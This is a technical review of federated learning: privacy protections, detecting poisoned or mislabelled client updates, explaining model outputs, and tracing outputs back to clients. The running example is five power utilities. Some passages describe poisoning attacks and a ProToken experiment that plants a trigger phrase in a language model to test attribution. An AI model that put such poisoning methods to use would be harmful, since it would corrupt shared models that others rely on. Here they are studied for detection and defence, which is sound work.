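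The noise needed to hide one client does not shrink when there are fewer clients. Suppose the cap keeps each client's change to a weight between −1 and 1, and the noise in the sum is typically around 5. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes keyboard models trained with 6,500 phones per round. The noise would be about 0.0008 when averaged over that many clients, but 1 when averaged over five utilities, which is as large as the biggest change any of them may make. Google's keyboard team also found quality harder to maintain when the training population was small.

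Differential privacy most limits what a model learns about rare cases. The keyboard team wants its models to learn what many people type and nothing that is unique to one person. Similarly, if only Coast has salt faults, a strict guarantee for whole clients prevents the model from learning much about those faults from Coast's data. A test at Coast would expose the weakness, so an auditor can still check whether the model works, though differential privacy may make it work less well.

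The same inequality limits any attempt to identify whose data caused a problem. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that Coast's data did or did not go into the model. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, nothing in the released model can make the auditor more than 73% sure either way. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 52%. No attribution method can exceed these limits using the released model alone, but they do not apply to an auditor who obtains the updates from before the noise was added.

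The utilities could protect single events instead of whole clients. Google rejected that for its keyboard because one person supplies many examples, which together could still reveal information about that person. For the utilities this may be an advantage, because the noise would hide whether any particular event was in the training data but could leave the combined effect of Coast's 1,000 events visible. Coast would have to accept that outsiders might learn something about its grid as a whole.

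### Testing clients in groups

A server can look for bad clients under secure aggregation by testing clients in groups, much as medical laboratories can test pooled blood samples. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) puts clients into overlapping groups and applies secure aggregation within each group. The server tests each group's combined model and infers from the pattern of results which clients are probably at fault.

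Suppose Inland, Coast and a third utility form one group, and Coast and the remaining two utilities form another. If only the first group's model tests badly, the likely source is Inland or the third utility, because Coast was also in the group that passed. If both models test badly, Coast is the simplest explanation, although one bad client in each group would produce the same result.

Overlapping groups can expose a single client's update. If one group had the same members as another plus Coast, subtracting one total from the other would reveal Coast's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection equals secure aggregation among $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients whose summed updates anyone can isolate by combining the group totals. In their main experiments, they divided 15 clients into eight groups of four, with $r = 4$, so each client's update was hidden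 among four instead of 15. The one round with group tests took about twice as much communication as an ordinary secure round.

In one experiment, five of the 15 clients had labelled their pictures of horses as deer. Without any defence, the final model misclassified 38.4% of horses as deer. Group testing reduced this to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% achievable if those five clients had been known from the start. Overall accuracy was 76.5% with group testing, compared with 80.5% if the five had been known.

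In that experiment, the clients' honest data were all alike. The results were worse on skin images that differed between clients, where the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a fifth of the groups. With five bad clients, the method more than halved the share of melanomas that the model mistook for moles. But it also excluded honest clients with unusual data, and average accuracy across the diagnoses fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. A more cautious rule for identifying suspects kept accuracy at 61.4%, but in the horse experiment the resulting model still misclassified 18.6% of horses as deer, about half the figure without any defence. The method could wrongly exclude a client like Coast, with its salt faults. The server also needs a small test set resembling the clients' data, which the utilities would have to agree to supply.

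### Comparing updates that nobody can read

Servers can also look for suspicious updates without reading any individual update. In the two-server design, each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each server. The servers can add numbers split this way without exchanging messages, but they have to communicate to multiply them, and measuring the distance between two updates takes one multiplication per weight. For an image network with 11 million weights and 32 clients, one established filter took 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for a single round.

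*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about 133 seconds. It first compresses each update to 2,332 numbers. Each number is the sum of all the weights, with plus and minus signs chosen at random. This takes only additions and subtractions, and it roughly preserves the distances between updates. The servers compare the compressed updates, discard the outliers and average the full versions of the rest. With four clients, a round of filtering took about 10 seconds, which is fast enough for training but not for checking a live alarm.

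When a fifth of the clients were malicious, the compressed filters blocked attacks about as well as the full ones, though Zhang and colleagues ran those tests on unencrypted updates to save time. Without an attack, compression reduced accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Privacy depends on the two servers never combining their parts, so the utilities would need two companies they trust not to collude. Distance measures how unusual an update is, so it can wrongly implicate a client whose grid really is different.

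A less demanding method is to monitor the training error that each client reports. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) reduced the weight of clients whose reported error jumped or stalled, and reached 84% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 41% without the defence. The evidence is weak because the test had only five clients and the attacker falsified only its reported errors. Plain averaging ignores those errors, so it is unclear why the undefended model did so badly. A careful attacker could also avoid detection by reporting plausible errors.

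### Whether privacy and auditability must conflict

Xhemrishi and colleagues call the trade-off between privacy and finding malicious clients fundamental. This is true by definition for client-level differential privacy, since a guarantee that hides Coast's influence also hides its mistakes. The claim is too strong for secure aggregation and encryption, because the clients can agree to reveal one more fact, such as a group's test result or the distance between two updates. This requires more computation and gives up a limited amount of privacy.

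Google's newer system shows that privacy and the ability to check whether training happened as stated can improve together. In the older system, phone owners could inspect only the software on their own phones, and doing so took great effort. In the newer system, which Daly and colleagues describe in a 2026 paper, phones upload encrypted training data that only listed programs running on trusted hardware can decrypt. Anyone can read those programs in a public log and check how they add the noise. In a live test, a keyboard model from the newer system used a third of the previous model's privacy budget, a measure of how much the training can reveal about one user. People typed just as well with the new model.

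The drawback is that the training data now leave the phone, and users have to rely on hardware with known security weaknesses. Outsiders can verify how the system protects privacy, but they still can't find out whose typing led to a bad suggestion.

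## Explaining what a federated model does

Engineers can look for an explanation of a false alarm without seeing the clients' updates. But SHAP, one of the most widely used tools, requires both the finished model and a sample of ordinary data to compare the alarm with. The aggregator has no such sample, and each client has only a sample of its own data.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", divides a model's output among the measurements that went into it. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and are a way of sharing a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. The contribution of a measurement is the change in the output when the model receives it. That change depends on which other measurements the model already has, so SHAP averages over every order in which they could arrive:

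$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of measurements and $S$ is any group of them without measurement $i$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the measurements in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so $v(S)$ is its average output when the measurements in $S$ keep their values from the alarm and the others take values from the reference data.

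Suppose the model's score for a salt fault is the voltage drop multiplied by the humidity, both on simple scales. An alarm at Coast has a drop of 4 and a humidity of 5, so its score is 20. The reference data is a single typical event at Inland, with a drop of 1 and a humidity of 1.

- With both values from the reference event, the score is 1 × 1 = 1.
- With only the drop from the alarm, it is 4 × 1 = 4.
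- With only the humidity from the alarm, it is 1 × 5 = 5.
- With both from the alarm, it is 4 × 5 = 20.

The drop adds 3 if it is added first and 15 if it is added after the humidity, so its SHAP value is the average, 9. The humidity adds 4 if it is added first and 16 if it is added after the drop, so its value is 10. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the explained event's score and the reference event's score, which is 19 for this alarm.

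Calculating Shapley values exactly requires four combinations for two measurements, but 65,536 for sixteen. Practical methods such as KernelSHAP, which works with any kind of model, therefore estimate the values from a selection of combinations.

### One output, two explanations

Coast's engineers would use their own reference data. Coast is damp, so a typical event there might have a drop of 1 and a humidity of 5. The four scores are then 5, 20, 5 and 20. The drop gets a SHAP value of 15 and the humidity gets 0.

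The model, the alarm and the score are the same as before, but Inland's engineers would report that humidity mattered slightly more than the voltage drop, while Coast's would report that it did not matter at all. Both would be right, because a SHAP value explains only why an output differs from the usual one, and a humidity of 5 is unusual at Inland but normal at Coast. The operator at Coast will probably want the comparison with what is usual at Coast, which the utility can calculate on its own computers without asking anyone.

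A regulator might want one explanation for the whole federation. The clients can produce it without pooling any data by averaging their SHAP values, weighted by how much data each client has. If each client calculates its values exactly, the average equals the SHAP values calculated on all the data together, because $v(S)$ is itself an average over the reference data. With weights of 9 to 1 for Inland and Coast, the drop has a SHAP value of 9.6 and the humidity 9. In practice each client estimates its values from a small sample, so the match is only approximate. The combined explanation also compares the alarm with a mixture of grids, mostly Inland's, that no operator works on.

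### Choosing among the clients' explanations

Bonsignori, Corbucci and colleagues, in *Interpreting Federated Learning by Aggregating SHAP Explanations*, argue against using a plain average of clients' explanations. The explanations will vary in quality because only some clients have data resembling the case in question. Their method, iFLASH, has four steps.

1. The server sends the case to every client.
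2. Each client calculates SHAP values with its own reference set. In the experiments this was 32 to 40 records, which the client picked by grouping its data into clusters and sampling from each.
3. Each client tests how faithful its explanation is and sends the SHAP values and the test result to the server.
4. The server combines the explanations, giving more weight to the better ones.

For the test in step 3, the client replaces one measurement at a time with its local average and records how confident the model remains in its original label. If the explanation is faithful, confidence should fall most when the measurements with the highest SHAP values are replaced. The score is the correlation between the SHAP values and the remaining confidence, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. It ranges from −1 to 1.

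Bonsignori and colleagues compare eight ways of combining the explanations. One of them turns each client's faithfulness score $s_c$ into a weight:

$$\phi = \sum_c \frac{(s_c+1)/2}{\sum_{c'} (s_{c'}+1)/2}\;\phi_c$$

If Coast's explanation scored 0.8 and Inland's 0.2, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and humidity would get a value of 4. The most successful rule averages only the explanations of the most faithful quarter of clients, chosen again for each case. With five utilities, a quarter would be one or two companies. The printed formula uses the first quartile as its cut-off, which by the usual convention would keep three quarters of the clients.

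The tests used five public tabular datasets, three with 12 or 16 clients and two with 50 to 150. For each record, Bonsignori and colleagues ranked the methods by how faithful the final explanation was. The table gives average ranks for two of the datasets, where 1 is best. "Dry bean" is used to classify beans into seven types, and "Dutch" to predict income from census records.

| Dataset and split | Most faithful quarter | Plain average | Pooled reference data |
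|---|---|---|---|
| Dry bean, 12 clients, even split | 1.6 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Dry bean, 12 clients, alpha 5.0 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Dry bean, 12 clients, alpha 0.99 | 2.7 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| Dutch, 70 clients, even split | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Dutch, 70 clients, alpha 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Dutch, 70 clients, alpha 0.99 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

The Dry bean comparisons covered eleven methods and the Dutch ones covered nine. Selecting the most faithful quarter of the explanations usually performed best, and it often beat explanations that used everyone's data. On an easier task, predicting whether an American earns more than $50,000, it only tied with two earlier federated methods. The benefit was small with many clients, probably because errors in individual explanations cancel out in a large average.

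These results favour the winning rule more than they should, because it selects explanations using the same kind of score that is used to judge the result, which gives it an advantage over a method that doesn't use the scores. The Dry bean scores were also negative on average for every method, so even the best one performed poorly there. The measurements that SHAP ranked highest were often not the ones whose removal lowered the model's confidence. Bonsignori and colleagues suggest that interactions between measurements may be the cause, since the test changes one measurement at a time.

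The procedure would also be awkward in a control room, because all five utilities would have to be online for each explanation and Coast would have to show four other companies a live event on its grid. Bonsignori and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may reveal something about a client's data, and they offer no formal privacy guarantee. In an earlier method, FedFCM, the clients build a joint reference set from clusters in their data and send it to the server. This reveals more about their data at the start, but afterwards anyone who has the set and the model can explain an output immediately, and they all get the same explanation.

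### Whether federation damages explanations

Different reference data can change an explanation even when the model is fixed. Federated training might also make the model itself harder to explain. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 37 studies that had appeared by April 2023, and only one had measured how federation affects explanations. In that study, which predicted the length of taxi journeys, the clients' own models ranked the inputs differently, but the combined rankings agreed with those of a centrally trained model.

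Another study in the review suggested that combining explanations has a drawback. Its clients trained models to detect attacks in system logs, and each model produced attention weights, numbers that indicate which log entries it relied on. The server merged these into one map of important entries. The merged map was more general, but patterns specific to one client faded. If the utilities merged their explanations this way, salt faults could well disappear from the merged map.

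The most detailed measurements so far come from *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, which tested heat maps from a detector of faked videos. The heat maps came from a method called Grad-CAM. An image network turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one visual feature appears. Grad-CAM works out how strongly the score for a label responds to each feature, weights the grids accordingly, adds them up and keeps the positive values:

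$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k a_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the grid for feature $k$, and $a_k$ is the gradient of the label's score with respect to that grid, averaged over its cells. This detector's grid had seven by seven cells, so the map could locate an eye or a mouth but not a fine edge. Grad-CAM needs only the model and the picture, so a federation that uses it avoids the problem of reference data.

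The data came from FaceForensics++, a public collection with 1,000 real video clips and 1,000 clips for each of five ways of faking a face. The experimenters extracted still images of faces from the clips and kept 12,037 for testing. They trained one network centrally, then trained the same design by federated averaging among five simulated clients at four values of alpha, which measures how evenly the clients' data are mixed. Each federated model trained for ten rounds, except the one at alpha 0.1, which trained for thirty.

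### Testing a heat map by covering the picture

A heat map can look sensible while marking regions the model never used. To test for this, the experimenters covered the hottest tenth of each picture with its average colour and recorded how far the model's confidence in the label "fake" fell. They then covered the hottest two tenths, three tenths and so on, up to the whole picture. The average fall is the "area over the perturbation curve", or AOPC:

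$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}(f_0 - f_k)$$

where $f_0$ is the confidence for the intact picture and $f_k$ the confidence with $k$ tenths covered. Suppose confidence starts at 0.90 and drops to 0.40 as soon as the hottest tenth is gone, then stays there. The AOPC is 0.50, and the map has found what mattered. If confidence holds at 0.90 until the last step and only then drops to 0.40, the AOPC is 0.05, because the map put the decisive region last. A negative AOPC means that covering the marked regions made the model more confident on average.

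The experimenters also compared each federated model's heat maps with the central model's. They took the hottest fifth of each map and divided the area both regions covered by the area at least one of them covered.

| Training | Accuracy | AOPC | Overlap with central heat maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.31% | 0.0694 | – |
| Federated, alpha 1.0 | 96.68% | 0.1657 | 0.513 |
| Federated, alpha 0.5 | 95.31% | 0.1080 | 0.547 |
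| Federated, alpha 0.3 | 94.43% | 0.0492 | 0.534 |
| Federated, alpha 0.1 | 78.42% | −0.0104 | 0.132 |

Federation did not always make the heat maps worse. At alpha 1.0, the AOPC was more than twice the central model's. At alpha 0.3, it was slightly lower than the central model's, although the paper's discussion at one point puts it higher. That difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.068 standard deviations. An overlap of just over 0.5 means about 70% of the hottest area was the same in both models.

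At alpha 0.1, the heat maps' overlap score was 0.132, barely better than the roughly 0.11 expected for two random regions that each cover a fifth of a picture. Twenty extra rounds of training had raised it only from 0.127. The paper concludes that the maps had become actively misleading, but the model may instead have made little use of the picture, leaving little for a heat map to show. Scores at alpha 0.1 varied far less from picture to picture than in the other settings, with a standard deviation of 0.06 against about 0.3, so covering the picture hardly changed the model's confidence. About five sixths of the clips are fakes. If the test images have the same mix, a detector that always answered "fake" would be right about 83% of the time, which is better than the model's 78.42%.

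The improvement at alpha 1.0 is harder to interpret. The paper suggests that averaging may discourage the model from relying on quirks of one client's data, or that the central model relied on scattered cues, but it does not settle the question. AOPC works well for comparing two heat maps of the same model but is less reliable for comparing different models. Some networks lose confidence when any part of a picture is covered, and the last of the ten steps covers the whole picture regardless of the map. Covering regions in random order would show how much of the AOPC comes from this general sensitivity, but the paper does not report such a test.

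The paper also reports a perfect rank correlation between alpha and the change in faithfulness, with a p-value below 0.001, but a p-value that small is impossible with only four settings. Four results can be ordered in 24 ways, two of which are perfectly monotonic (one rising, one falling), so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. Each setting also had only one training run, so another run might have changed the order of the middle values. The experimenters randomly split individual face images, rather than whole clips, between training and testing, so nearly identical frames from one clip could appear in both. This probably inflates the accuracy figures.

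The study gives good reason to distrust heat maps when the clients' data are extremely different, though in this case a simple accuracy test would have revealed the problem first. Its evidence that federation improves explanations is weaker. Its advice to measure faithfulness before releasing a model is sound either way, and a utility could follow it using its own events, covering random parts of the input as a control.

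### Models that people can read directly

SHAP and Grad-CAM describe a network from the outside. A federation could instead train a model simple enough to read, which would serve as its own explanation. Keeping the model simple is difficult once several clients have contributed. In one study that Lopez-Ramos and colleagues reviewed, each client produced a set of fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true, and the server merged the sets. The merged model had more rules than a centrally trained one, but it let the server detect where clients' rules contradicted each other. This would be valuable to the utilities. If a rule from Coast classified a flicker as a salt fault and one from Inland classified it as a broken sensor, the conflict would be visible.

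*An Interpretable Client Decision Tree Aggregation Process for Federated Learning* (Argente-Garrido, Zuheros and colleagues, 2024) merges the clients' decision trees into one. Each client grows a tree and sends it to the server, which passes it to the other clients to test on their own data. The server discards trees whose average result is below the mean. It then turns every path through the remaining trees into a rule, combines the rules that do not contradict each other, and grows a new tree from the combinations.

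Suppose one of Coast's rules gives a 90% chance of a line fault when the voltage drop is above 5, and one of Inland's gives a 40% chance when humidity is above 80. The combined rule applies when both conditions hold. The server adds the probabilities for each label, giving 1.3 for a line fault and 0.7 for the alternative, so the combined rule's label is "line fault". Coast's tree counts as much as Inland's, although Coast has a ninth of the data. But if Coast's tree is good at salt faults and poor at everything the other four utilities see, the filter will probably remove it before the rules are combined.

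Combining rules can also change them. When two clients' rules set different limits on the same measurement, one version of the method keeps the looser limit. For example, a rule for values above 32.5 and one for values above 35 become a single rule for values above 32.5, which covers cases that the second client's rule excluded. An auditor who traced the combined rule back to that client would find a limit of 35 instead.

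The final tree stays small because the designers limit its depth. The version that uses CART, a standard method for growing trees, allows at most five questions in a row, so the tree has at most 32 end points however many clients take part. Accuracy results were mixed. With 50 clients and uneven data, trees based on an older method, ID3, were more accurate than the average local tree on all four datasets. At predicting credit-card defaults, for example, they scored 81.05% against 73.56%. On the income dataset, however, accuracy rose from 76.77% to 78.04% while a score that counts every class equally fell from 64.13 to 52.43, a sign that the merged tree did poorly on one of the classes. The CART version was less accurate than the local trees on a dataset of nursery-school applications, at 76.7% against 83.15%.

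**Weighted rules.** A single shallow tree can miss a good deal. RuleFit, an established method, takes short rules from hundreds of small trees and adds up their effects:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k\, r_k(x) + \sum_j \beta^*_j\, l_j(x_j)$$

Each rule $r_k$ equals 1 when its conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and the terms $l_j$ let a measurement have a steady effect as well. A penalty on the size of the coefficients $\beta$ pushes many of them to exactly zero, which removes those rules from the model.

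Wan, Tanioka and Shimokawa (2026), in *Federated Rule Ensemble Method in Medical Data*, adapted this to federations. If hospitals chose their own cut-offs, one might split patients at age 57.1 and another at 57.4, producing two rules where one would do. To avoid this, the clients first send the server histograms of their data, with noise added for privacy, and the server uses the totals to set a short list of shared cut-offs. Each client grows its trees with those cut-offs and sends the resulting rules to the server, which removes duplicates. The clients then jointly fit the rules' coefficients over 300 rounds.

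In simulations with 1,000 cases spread evenly over five clients, the federated model was 88.8% accurate when the measurements had linear effects, compared with 89.7% for RuleFit trained centrally. With curved effects, accuracy was 86.3% for the federated model, 89.5% for centrally trained RuleFit, and 83.7% for clients working alone. When there were 20 clients with 50 cases each, accuracy fell to 66.7% for clients working alone but was 88.2% for the federated model.

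Shared cut-offs roughly halved the model on the curved version, from 408 terms to about 210, which is still a lot to read. The smaller model was also 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate. On real records of 371 injured patients from three hospitals, the model had 82 rules for predicting death, and several of the most important ones overlap. Four of the top five lower the odds of death for younger patients whose injuries are below a very high level of severity. A conscious 30-year-old with moderate injuries meets all four, which together lower the odds by about 55%, though no single rule lowers them by more than a fifth. A doctor can check any one rule against medical knowledge, but has to combine many to understand a prediction.

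**Additive curves.** A neural additive model is an additive model in which a small network produces each measurement's curve:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Engineers can plot each $f_j$ as a curve to see how much a given voltage or humidity adds to the score. In FedNAMs, the federated version, clients train such a model together. The model has one curve for each measurement, so 16 measurements give 16 curves regardless of how many clients contribute.

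If the server averages the weights of these small networks, the resulting curve is not necessarily the average of the clients' curves, for the same reason that an averaged network is not an ensemble. Auditors should therefore plot the final model's curves rather than assume they lie midway between the clients'. The model's accuracy depends on whether the measurements act separately. A sum of curves cannot reproduce the score used earlier, voltage drop times humidity, because the effect of humidity there depends on the size of the drop. The model would need an extra surface for that pair, and people would have to read another plot for every pair added.

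### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Differences between clients' SHAP values do not show what the model learned from each client. In the salt-fault example, Inland gave humidity a value of 10 and Coast gave it 0 because their reference data differed, although the model was the same. The SHAP values would have been the same whether the model's formula had come from Coast's training data alone, Inland's alone or both. The weights in iFLASH have the same limit. A high weight for Coast means that Coast's data were useful for explaining this alarm, but it does not show whether Coast's updates caused the alarm.

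Readable models preserve a little more history. For instance, a server could record which client first proposed a rule. In federated RuleFit, though, all the clients jointly determine the rule's weight. Argente-Garrido and colleagues give an example from the nursery-school data in which a client's own tree and the merged tree apply the same four conditions to an application and classify it differently. The merged tree was right, but its conditions alone cannot show what the other clients contributed to that result.

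An explanation also cannot establish that an output is correct. A flicker might mean a salt fault at Coast but a failing sensor at Inland. If the model labels it a salt fault at both sites, engineers who use one shared reference set will get two identical explanations. Both explanations will be faithful, even though the Inland label is wrong. The operator at Inland can notice the mistake only by having information about the grid that the model lacks.

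## Tracing an output back to the clients behind it

An explanation of the false alarm may show that the model relied on a humidity reading, but the other four utilities still want to know whether it learned to do so from Coast. The fastest methods of client attribution rely on averaging, which lets an auditor split each of the model's neurons exactly into one part per client, even though an averaged network is not an ensemble.

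### Splitting one neuron among the clients

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through an activation function such as ReLU. Let $z$ be the list of inputs, $w_k$ client $k$'s weights for this neuron and $p_k = n_k/n$ the client's share of the data. The global neuron's weights are the weighted average of the clients' weights, so its total is

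$$\Big(\sum_k p_k w_k\Big)\cdot z = \sum_k p_k\,(w_k\cdot z)$$

The global neuron's pre-activation value is therefore a weighted sum of the pre-activation values the clients' neurons would have on the same input. Client $k$ contributes $p_k (w_k \cdot z)$.

Suppose two clients with equal amounts of data have weights (2, 0) and (0, 1) for the same neuron, and the input is (1, 3). Their own neurons would give 2 and 3, and each client counts for half, so their shares are 1 and 1.5. The averaged neuron has weights (1, 0.5) and gives 2.5, which is the sum of the two shares.

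Each client's share of a neuron's value must be computed on the input that the global model's previous layer produced. If an auditor ran each client's whole network separately, the layers would receive different inputs and the shares would no longer add up. The split is also exact only before the activation function. If two clients' shares are 3 and −4, the total is −1 and a ReLU neuron outputs 0, and there is no obvious way to divide that zero between them. Extending the split from single neurons to the model's final output therefore requires an approximation.

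### How TraceFL works

Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, use gradients for that approximation. The aggregator does all the work, in six steps.

1. It runs the input through the global model and records the output of every neuron.
2. It calculates the gradient of the model's output with respect to each neuron, which measures how much a small change in that neuron would change the result.
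3. It works out each client's share of each neuron, using the recorded outputs of the previous layer as the input.
4. It multiplies each share by the neuron's gradient, so that neurons with no bearing on this output drop out.
5. It adds up each client's results over all neurons, counting later layers more heavily because they hold features closer to the final decision.
6. It converts the clients' totals into percentages that add up to 100.

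Steps 2 to 5 give client $k$ the score

$$T_k = \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j\, p_k\,(w_{k,j}\cdot z_j)$$

where $j$ runs over the neurons, $c_j$ is the gradient and $\beta_j$ is the layer weighting. The last step uses a standard function called softmax:

$$\tilde T_k = \frac{e^{T_k}}{\sum_i e^{T_i}}$$

If the neuron in the example has a gradient of 2 and is the only one that counts, the two clients score 2 and 3. Softmax converts these scores to 27% and 73%, although the actual split was 40 to 60. With a gradient of 20, the scores would be 20 and 30, and the second client would get 99.995% for the same split. Softmax depends on the difference between scores, so scaling up all the scores makes the result look more certain.

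Gill and colleagues suggest reading the percentages as a level of confidence. The percentages are safe to use for ranking clients, but the utilities should not use them to split the cost of a blackout.

### Tests with mislabelled data

The TraceFL tests covered six datasets: two of medical images, two of everyday images and digits, and two of text. They used four network architectures, including an early GPT language model with 117 million parameters. The federations had 100 to 1,000 clients, and in most tests ten of them took part in each round. When the global model labelled an input correctly, TraceFL named a "responsible" client 99.12% of the time.

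Gill and colleagues also tested TraceFL on planted faults. They took one client out of ten and relabelled one class of its examples as another, for instance a type of colon tissue as fat. TraceFL correctly identified the client behind the global model's resulting mistakes 99.3% of the time across 18 settings. FedDebug, an earlier system from the same group, was correct 32% of the time on the images and cannot handle text.

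*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) looks for the client whose model behaves least like the others. The aggregator generates random images, so it needs no real data. It runs every client's model on these images and records which neurons become active. It then leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. The client whose removal leaves the highest count is the suspect.

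Suppose four utilities' models activate neurons 1, 2 and 3 on a random input, while the fifth utility's model activates neurons 3 and 4. The first four models share three active neurons, but any group of four that includes the fifth shares only one, so the fifth utility is the suspect.

In its own tests, FedDebug found a single faulty client whose labels were all wrong every time, across 36 settings with 10 to 50 clients. When 40% of the labels were wrong, the success rate was about 58% with one architecture and 87.5% with another. The clients in FedDebug's tests differed only in how much data they had, not systematically in which classes they saw. The TraceFL tests were harder because the faulty client had wrong labels for only one class and honest clients had different mixes of classes. In the TraceFL tests, at an alpha of 0.3, FedDebug never found the faulty client in either medical dataset.

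FedDebug could wrongly flag Coast, because Coast's salt faults could make its model differ from the other clients' models. It also flags a client even when none is at fault. Because it compares whole models, it cannot link a client to a particular false alarm.

FedDebug's record-keeping may be more useful to the utilities than its detection. It stores the clients' models from each round, so engineers can step back through earlier rounds while live training continues. Once they identify a bad client, they can remove it and retrain from the round where the trouble began. The recording added about 1.2% to the time a round takes.

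### ProToken and language models

A language model generates its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on the ones before it. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, January 2026) applies the same split to every token in turn. To save time, it uses only two layers in each of the network's last few blocks. It runs each client's version of those layers on the global model's inputs and uses the gradient of the chosen token's score to weight each result. A client's score for the whole reply is the sum of its scores for all the tokens.

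Such an attribution is difficult to check. A language model has learned a great deal before federated training starts, so nobody can be certain which client, if any, taught it an ordinary answer. The experimenters therefore had two of the six clients train on prompts that contained a nonsense phrase, each followed by the same one-sentence refusal. If the finished model gave that refusal when a prompt contained the phrase, it must have learned to do so from those two clients.

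ProToken correctly identified one of the two clients in 98.62% of cases on average across 16 configurations, which paired four models of 270 million to 1 billion parameters with four subjects: medicine, finance, mathematics and programming. Accuracy was lowest, down to 40%, in the early rounds, when the model had barely learned the phrase. In a larger test with 55 clients, 25 of which trained on the phrase, accuracy was 92.00% for one model and 95.24% for another.

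Naming any of the planted clients counted as a right answer, so random guessing would score 33% with six clients and 45% with 55. The main results are far above that, but one side experiment's result is not. When Gill and colleagues used single layers without the gradients, accuracy fell from 66.34% to 35.71%. The lower figure is about what guessing would give, although they describe it as a meaningful signal. The clients' shares of the neurons seem to be of very little use without the gradients to identify the relevant neurons.

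The planted phrase is also easy to trace because it is distinctive and only a few clients trained the model to produce it. An ordinary false alarm is harder to trace because all five utilities have probably contributed to it.

### What "responsible" means

In TraceFL's tests on correct outputs, an answer counted as right if the named client held training examples with the predicted label. If four out of ten clients hold that label, a random guess is right 40% of the time. When the clients' data are fairly similar, almost any answer would pass. The tests with planted faults are much better evidence, because only one client in ten was at fault.

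A client that holds many training examples with a given label is responsible for outputs of that label only in a weak sense. If most of the federation's salt faults come from Coast, TraceFL will probably point to Coast whenever the model outputs "salt fault", whether or not the output is correct and however carefully Coast labelled its data. The four other utilities would be wrong to treat this as proof that Coast made a mistake.

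The formula can also favour large clients, because a client's weights come mostly from the global model that every client received at the start of the round. Suppose a neuron gave 10 on some input before the round. Inland's training leaves it at 10, and Coast's raises it to 20. With data shares of 0.9 for Inland and 0.1 for Coast, the new global neuron gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11. Coast caused the whole increase, but Inland's term is 9 and Coast's is 2, so Inland ranks first if the gradient is positive.

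An auditor can avoid this by splitting only the change made in the round, which gives 0 for Inland and 1 for Coast. The result also depends on whether the auditor follows TraceFL's formula or its printed pseudocode. The pseudocode leaves out the data shares, and without them Coast would come first, by 20 to 10. ProToken's formula omits them too, but this made no difference in its main tests because all the clients had the same amount of data.

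### The influence of earlier rounds

TraceFL and ProToken use the client models from a single round, but a model learns most of its behavior in earlier rounds. If Coast trained the model to label a flicker as a salt fault in round 50 and then missed round 200, an analysis of round 200 cannot identify Coast. A client that has just joined is unlikely to be the main source of a label the model could already predict, yet the TraceFL paper presents the method's ability to identify first-time participants as a strength.

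Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026), in *FedAttr*, show that evidence from a single round can be misleading. In their scenario, a publisher hides a statistical watermark in its documents and wants to know which clients trained a language model on them without permission. Three of ten clients had done so. Testing each client's updated model for the watermark wrongly flagged 57% to 71% of the innocent clients, because the global model that every client started the round from already carried the watermark.

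To fix this, they subtract the starting model's watermark score from the client's score and combine the differences over five rounds. This identified all three guilty clients and no innocent ones. It was less reliable when the clients' data differed greatly. At an alpha of 0.1 it found only 67% of the guilty clients, and at 0.05 it also flagged 11% of the innocent ones. The method needs something that a detector can score, like a watermark, which a false alarm on a grid doesn't have.

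Unlike TraceFL, FedDebug and ProToken, FedAttr does not need the clients' individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. It estimates a client's update by comparing the totals of random groups that include the client with those of groups that do not. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on what one such estimate reveals, but the server sees much more than one estimate. In the main experiment, it collected 100 group totals per round from ten clients. Each total is an equation in the ten unknown updates, so a curious server could almost certainly solve for all ten.

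A federation that keeps its updates can add up each client's influence over many rounds. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, do this after a model in service has given an input $x$ the wrong label $y$:

$$s_k = -\sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)\cdot g_{k,t}$$

Here $g_{k,t}$ is client $k$'s update in stored round $t$, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\ell$ is the loss for the wrong label, which is small when the model is confident in that label. An update that points against the gradient $\nabla\ell$ makes the mistake more likely and gets a positive score.

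In their tests, a fifth of the clients were attackers who wanted certain inputs to receive a label of their choice. Used alone, the score wrongly flagged 10 to 16% of the honest clients in 13 of 15 tests. Many of those clients simply had many genuine examples with the attackers' label, just as Coast has many genuine salt faults.

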